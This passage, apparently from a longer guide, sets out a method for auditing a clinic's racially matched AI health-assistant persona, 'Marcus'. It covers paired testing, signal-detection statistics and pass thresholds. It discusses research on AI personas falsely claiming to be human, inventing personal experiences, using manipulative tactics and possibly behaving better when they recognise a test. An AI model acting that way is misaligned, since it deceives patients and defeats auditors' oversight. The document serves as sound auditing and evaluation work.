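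The auditor should ask for the complete instructions, the model's version number, the parts of the patient's record that Marcus can see, and any rule that assigns a persona. The clinic's records of earlier versions are just as useful, because they can show why the clinic chose Marcus. Getting more patients to collect their pills is a reasonable goal, but if the clinic chose him because patients asked fewer questions, the auditor should check in the later steps whether he discourages them from asking.

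### Sending in paired test users

Discrimination researchers have long used matched pairs to find unequal treatment. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented CVs and assigned the names at random, so the applicants' qualifications couldn't explain a gap in callbacks. CVs with names common among White Americans drew about 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans.

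To apply this method to Marcus, the auditor would create two patients who both report a reading of 150 over 95 and admit to skipping pills, but whose messages contain different cues to their race. The auditor would then compare four things:

- the life story that the assistant claims
- its medical advice
- its tone
- what it offers, such as an appointment with a pharmacist or only the address of the barbershop

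A patient sees only his own conversation, so he can't tell whether someone else got a better offer.

A language model's replies vary by chance, so a few screenshots couldn't show why Liv, Meta's chatbot, told users different family histories. The auditor should send each message many times and compare the differences in replies within pairs with the differences in replies to identical messages. Suppose Marcus mentions an illness of his own in 10% of conversations with one kind of test user and 5% with the other. The auditor would need about 430 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This would be slow with human testers, but software can do it cheaply.

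The choice of identity cue can change an audit's result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models for advice about health, salaries and the law, and measured how each cue shifted the answers compared with no cue. The shifts caused by Black and White cues of the same type had a correlation of 0.98, while those caused by different types of cue for the same group had a correlation of only 0.66. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some cues suggested that it favoured Black users and others suggested the opposite. An auditor who used only names could therefore approve an assistant that would fail a test using dialect. A careful audit would use names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements of identity, and report the results for each separately.

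The auditor should also choose the comparisons in advance, because making enough of them will turn up a few differences by chance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management? (2026)* describes earlier name-based audits that found that models gave worse advice to users with names associated with women and racial minorities. But it also describes a replication covering hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of 36 planned comparisons was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as changing their names.

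Dialect tests need particular care. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms (2025)* reports that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, was more likely to give poor answers to questions in minoritised English dialects, especially when they contained typing errors. Software had converted the questions into each dialect, so the paper treats the result as evidence of bias against that text, and not directly against the dialect's speakers. The auditor could get closer to real speech by asking local men to write the messages.

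According to the same paper, auditors without direct access to a chatbot's software can either type every question by hand, which is slow, or build a copy, which may behave differently. The clinic can spare its auditor this choice by providing access in the first step.

### Counting false claims

*RealityTest (2026)*, from the UK AI Security Institute, shows that people use many ways to find out whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers asked 784 people what they would say in an ambiguous conversation. Only 31% of the resulting questions were direct, such as "Are you a bot?" Another 18% were about the other party's life, such as "Are you married?", and 37% of responses didn't openly probe the matter. A patient may be more likely to ask Marcus how long he has had high blood pressure than whether he is software, so the auditor should ask both questions.

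When asked directly, the 17 text models in the study disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time. The wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation and the choice of model for 18%. Adding the instruction "Never say you are AI" reduced disclosure to between 3% and 27%. The study gives "No, I'm Marcus — just a regular guy" as an example of a false claim to be human.

*Disclosure By Design (2026)* combines 20 questions about identity with 35 sets of instructions, which makes 700 tests for each model. The clinic's auditor could use the same format, with a similar list of questions and the real instructions for each version of the assistant. The auditor should ask the questions both at the start and late in a long conversation, because in *RealityTest*, 20 earlier exchanges sometimes made disclosure much more likely and sometimes much less, depending on the subject.

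A model can admit to being an AI and still make other false claims. Diep counted a reply as disclosure even if the model then continued in character, so "I'm an AI, but I remember skipping my pills" would pass. The auditor needs separate counts of claims to be human, claims to belong to a group and invented experiences, and should note whether the user had asked for role-play. The auditor could also usefully count the eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues tracked, but would have to add appeals to shared identity, which are not among them.

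If Marcus fails, the clinic may be able to improve him by changing a sentence. In Diep's experiment with the neurosurgeon persona, adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%. The vaguer "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2%. Even with the better instruction, a third of replies still contained no disclosure, so the clinic would have to test its correction too.

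The audit also needs a large sample. If Marcus makes no false claims in 300 conversations, his true rate could still be as high as 1%. For a service that handles 10,000 conversations a month, that would be 100 false claims a month.

### Asking the community about caricature

The raters in the fourth step should be Black men from the area, preferably with high blood pressure, who did not help to write Marcus. The clinic should pay them. They would read a mix of conversations with Marcus, conversations with the plain assistant, and messages by real community health workers, without knowing which was which. They would rate how much each one relied on stereotypes and mark the phrases that bothered them. The health workers' messages are included for comparison, since raters may object to phrases that real people use.

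Raters will disagree. Claire and colleagues interviewed 12 people who used AI companions and found that they drew the line between culture and stereotype in different places. Some disliked overt references to race but still expected a companion to respond in a culturally distinctive way. An average score could hide this disagreement. If most raters think Marcus is fine but a fifth find him insulting, the clinic needs to know why that fifth object.

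A questionnaire can supplement the ratings. Claire and colleagues had three models play people of different races and complete standard tests of aggression and submissiveness. All three made Asian personas more submissive than White ones. On an aggression scale from 29 to 145, Ministral-14B's Black male personas scored 21 points higher than otherwise identical White ones, and Qwen 3.5-9B's scored about eight points higher. GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference. Marcus's temperament could therefore change if the clinic switched models, even if it kept his instructions. The questionnaire would be an easy way to check for this, though traits it detects may never appear in a conversation about pills.

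If the clinic had a language model imitate the raters to save money, a simulated panel of Black men could share the stereotypes that the clinic wanted it to detect. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared simulated survey answers with real ones and found that models greatly exaggerate how far identity determines opinion. For example, Americans' politics explained only about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. More capable models did no better.

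### Testing sound and unsound advice

The fifth step tests whether people who get advice from a matched persona can still tell good advice from bad. Volunteers from the population the clinic serves would each talk to one version of the assistant, chosen at random. The assistant would give some of them good advice and others bad advice, and the auditor would record who accepted it.

The dialect experiment by Basoah and colleagues is a good model because it measured what people did with each suggestion. The researchers also had a separate group rate the questions beforehand and kept only the difficult ones, so participants had a reason to consider the assistant's help. Nobody should receive bad advice about their own medicine, so participants in the clinic's trial could advise an invented patient, and the auditor would explain every error before they left.

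Akbulut and colleagues protected participants in a similar way by asking them to choose between invented food supplements. Each supplement had advantages and drawbacks, so there was no correct choice, and the experiment could measure the model's influence but not whether people had become better or worse judges of its advice. The clinic's trial would mainly have to add a measure of that judgment.

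Their results also show that the clinic can't replace the trial with a count of manipulative tactics. The version told to manipulate used far more of these tactics than the version given only a goal, but often changed no more minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. The effects were weakest on health, where the version given only a goal was less likely than printed-style information cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a trial in one population may not predict results in another.

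Suppose the trial finds that people accept 60% of sound advice from the plain assistant and 70% from Marcus. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much unsound advice they accept from each. Signal detection theory separately measures how well people tell two things apart and how readily they say yes. *Beyond AI advice (2026)* applies the theory to AI advice, defining the hit rate, H, as the share of correct advice that people follow and the false-alarm rate, F, as the share of incorrect advice that they follow.

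We can model the patient as forming an impression of how sound each piece of advice is and accepting the advice if that impression is strong enough. His impressions of sound and unsound advice form two overlapping bell curves. **Sensitivity**, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making (2019)* explains. When d′ is zero, he can't tell sound advice from unsound advice. The **threshold**, c, is how far his cut-off for accepting advice lies from the midpoint between the curves. He tends to reject advice when c is positive and accept it when c is negative.

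The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the plain assistant, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(20%) is −0.84, so d′ is 1.09 and c is 0.29. The table adds two possible results for Marcus. All the figures are invented.

| Version | Accept sound advice | Accept unsound advice | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
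|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Marcus, if people become more compliant | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Marcus, if people become better judges | 70% | 18% | 1.44 | 0.20 |

If acceptance of unsound advice rises to 30%, Marcus has made people more willing to accept both sound and unsound advice, but no better at telling them apart. Sensitivity falls slightly, because the rise from 20% to 30% for unsound advice is larger in standard deviations than the rise from 60% to 70% for sound advice. If acceptance of unsound advice drops to 18%, people have become better judges, perhaps because they listen to Marcus more closely.

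A lower threshold is not always harmful. *Beyond AI advice* finds that a neutral threshold is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. If the clinic's assistant is right much more often than the patients are, they might benefit from accepting more of what it tells them, even if they sometimes accept a mistake.

To tell these outcomes apart, the trial has to compare two gains: the rise in acceptance of sound advice and the rise in acceptance of unsound advice. This requires four groups, or cells, because each of the two versions gives both kinds of advice. If each person judges one piece of advice, the number needed in each cell to detect a 10-point difference between the gains is roughly:

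n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6×0.4 + 0.7×0.3 + 0.2×0.8 + 0.3×0.7) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 640

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The products in the second bracket measure how much chance variation each cell contributes, using the acceptance rates from the compliant result.

The trial would need about 2,600 people in total to give a margin of error of about 0.2 on a change in d′. The auditor could then be confident about a rise from 1.09 to 1.44, but could not distinguish a fall to 1.05 from no change.

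Testing all five versions of the assistant would take ten cells and about 6,400 people. Google DeepMind can recruit that many, but a local clinic can't. Asking each person to judge several pieces of advice would reduce the number, although one person's answers tend to be similar and so add less information than answers from different people. The clinic could also test only two versions. The best pair would be Marcus and an assistant with the same everyday language and local knowledge but no name, face or life story, because that is the honest alternative the clinic could actually use.

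At the end, the auditor could tell participants that the clinic had chosen Marcus to match them, then ask whether they objected and whether they would still take his advice. Their answers would give some evidence of whether the persona passes the moral tests of disclosure and later endorsement.

### Monitoring after launch

A single session can't show how a patient will respond to Marcus after a year. In the study by Velez and colleagues, average trust in the custom-built chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during the first month. A patient who checks Marcus's advice in the first week may stop checking it by the tenth week.

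After launch, the auditor could check a random sample of conversations each month for false claims and compare patients' prescription refills and blood pressure across versions. Real mistakes, such as wrong opening hours or a misread dose, would be especially informative because the clinic could see whether Marcus's patients were less likely to question them than patients with the plain version.

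The clinic shouldn't treat long conversations as a sign of success. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs (2026)* analysed the chats of people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to last longer after a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. Deeply involved users may have prompted such messages, so the chatbot's words didn't necessarily cause the extra length. But if the clinic chose personas for engagement, it could end up favouring those that make false claims.

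Enjoyment can be misleading too. *CompanionBench (2026)* scores the substance of a companion's help separately from its warmth. Models designed for role-play ranked near the bottom despite being the most immersive. Patients may rate Marcus highly as company while getting worse help from him.

Monitoring creates a privacy problem because the conversations contain medical details, and comparing groups requires the auditor to know patients' race. Deleting names may not be enough. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study in which models could recover demographic information from the prose of anonymised CVs. The clinic could limit the risk by sampling only patients who agree, having the auditor read the messages on the clinic's computers, and deleting the audit copies afterwards. Sampling only patients who agree would leave out those who refuse, and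 they may be the ones who trust the clinic least.

### Where an audit can go wrong

Simulated users are cheap but poor substitutes for people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated customers with people in four countries who completed shopping tasks with an AI agent. The simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions. Success rates in the simulation differed from the real ones by an average of 11.7 percentage points for American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American English. Simulations would therefore be least reliable for many of the patients the clinic designed Marcus to help.

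The Google DeepMind researchers also found more manipulative tactics in simulated conversations than in real ones. An auditor can use simulated patients to find out what might go wrong with Marcus, but needs real conversations to estimate how often it goes wrong.

An audit's result can depend on which AI judge scores the conversations. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models encouraged simulated users who were becoming too attached to them. Two AI judges scored all 800 conversations and ranked them similarly, with an overall correlation of 0.80. Yet they reached opposite conclusions in 10 of the 24 planned comparisons, mainly because they used the bottom of the scoring scale differently. In *DarkBench*, a Gemini judge was more lenient than two other judges when assessing whether Gemini models unfairly favoured their own company. An auditor should use judges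 from several developers, check them against human ratings, and treat the result for Marcus as inconclusive if it depends on which judge scores him.

A model that recognises a test may also behave better during the audit than it does with patients. Singh and colleagues saw no sign in the replies that any model had recognised a test, but a model could do so without mentioning it. Some demographic audits use prompts that are easy to spot, such as a message that begins with the note "User is a Black male", which hardly resembles a text from a patient. The auditor could replay messages from patients who had given permission and compare the results with live conversations. If Marcus invented an experience in 1% of tests but 5% of real chats, the clinic should rely on the 5% figure.

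Small groups also make the results imprecise. If only 20 people see each combination of persona and advice, an acceptance rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 points. If all 20 accept, d′ becomes infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction (2026)* uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of people, so 20 out of 20 becomes 97.6%. This makes the calculation possible but adds no information. Several clinics could pool their data, although that might hide differences between, say, African American men and recent immigrants from Nigeria. Otherwise, a small clinic would have to rely more on interviews and counts of false claims, which don't require many patients.

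Whoever pays for an audit may also bias it. Google DeepMind tested its own model in its manipulation study. The company published its methods, and independent academics chaired the board that supervised the research ethics, but company researchers still decided what to measure. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute has no chatbot to sell, though it may have political reasons to emphasise some risks over others. Outsiders such as the *DarkBench* team are freer to criticise but may not get access to private instructions.

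For Marcus, the clinic could pay for the audit and provide access, and a patients' group could choose the auditor. The auditor should receive a fixed fee whatever the result, register the plan before testing begins, and have the right to publish the findings. Without these protections, an auditor who hopes for more work from the clinic has a reason to be lenient.

### What would count as a pass

The thresholds in the table are proposals, since no accepted standard exists. Each combines a measurement with a judgment that can't be made from the data alone.

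| Test | Proposed pass | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test users | Medical advice and offers differ no more than they do between identical messages | Which differences in tone are welcome |
| False claims | None in 1,000 conversations, except in role-play that the user requested | Whether a health assistant should allow such role-play at all |
| Caricature | Raters find Marcus no more stereotyped than messages from real health workers, and fewer than one in ten find him insulting | How many insulted people are too many |
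| Sound and unsound advice | Acceptance of sound advice clearly rises, and the trial rules out a rise of five points or more for unsound advice | How much extra risk the benefit can justify |
| Use after launch | False claims remain as rare as in testing, and patients' health is no worse than with the plain assistant | Who has the power to switch Marcus off |

The wording of the fourth test matters because a trial with too few participants will often find no significant rise in acceptance of unsound advice, even if Marcus causes one. To rule out a rise of five points when Marcus causes none, the trial would need about 1,000 people in each cell that receives unsound advice. If the clinic can't recruit that many, it should conclude that it doesn't know whether Marcus is safe.

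Someone could reasonably object that five points is too strict. If nearly all of the assistant's advice is sound and its rare mistakes aren't dangerous, a persona that makes patients readier to accept all of it could do more good than harm. The clinic might therefore let Marcus discuss exercise but use the plain assistant for anything involving doses.

Other people would reject this kind of trade-off when the claims are false. If the scare Marcus invented saved lives, someone who opposes deception could still fail him, while a supporter might want to relax the rule. The clinic should settle these questions with its patients before the trial begins, because it will be tempted to move the thresholds once it knows whether Marcus has met them.
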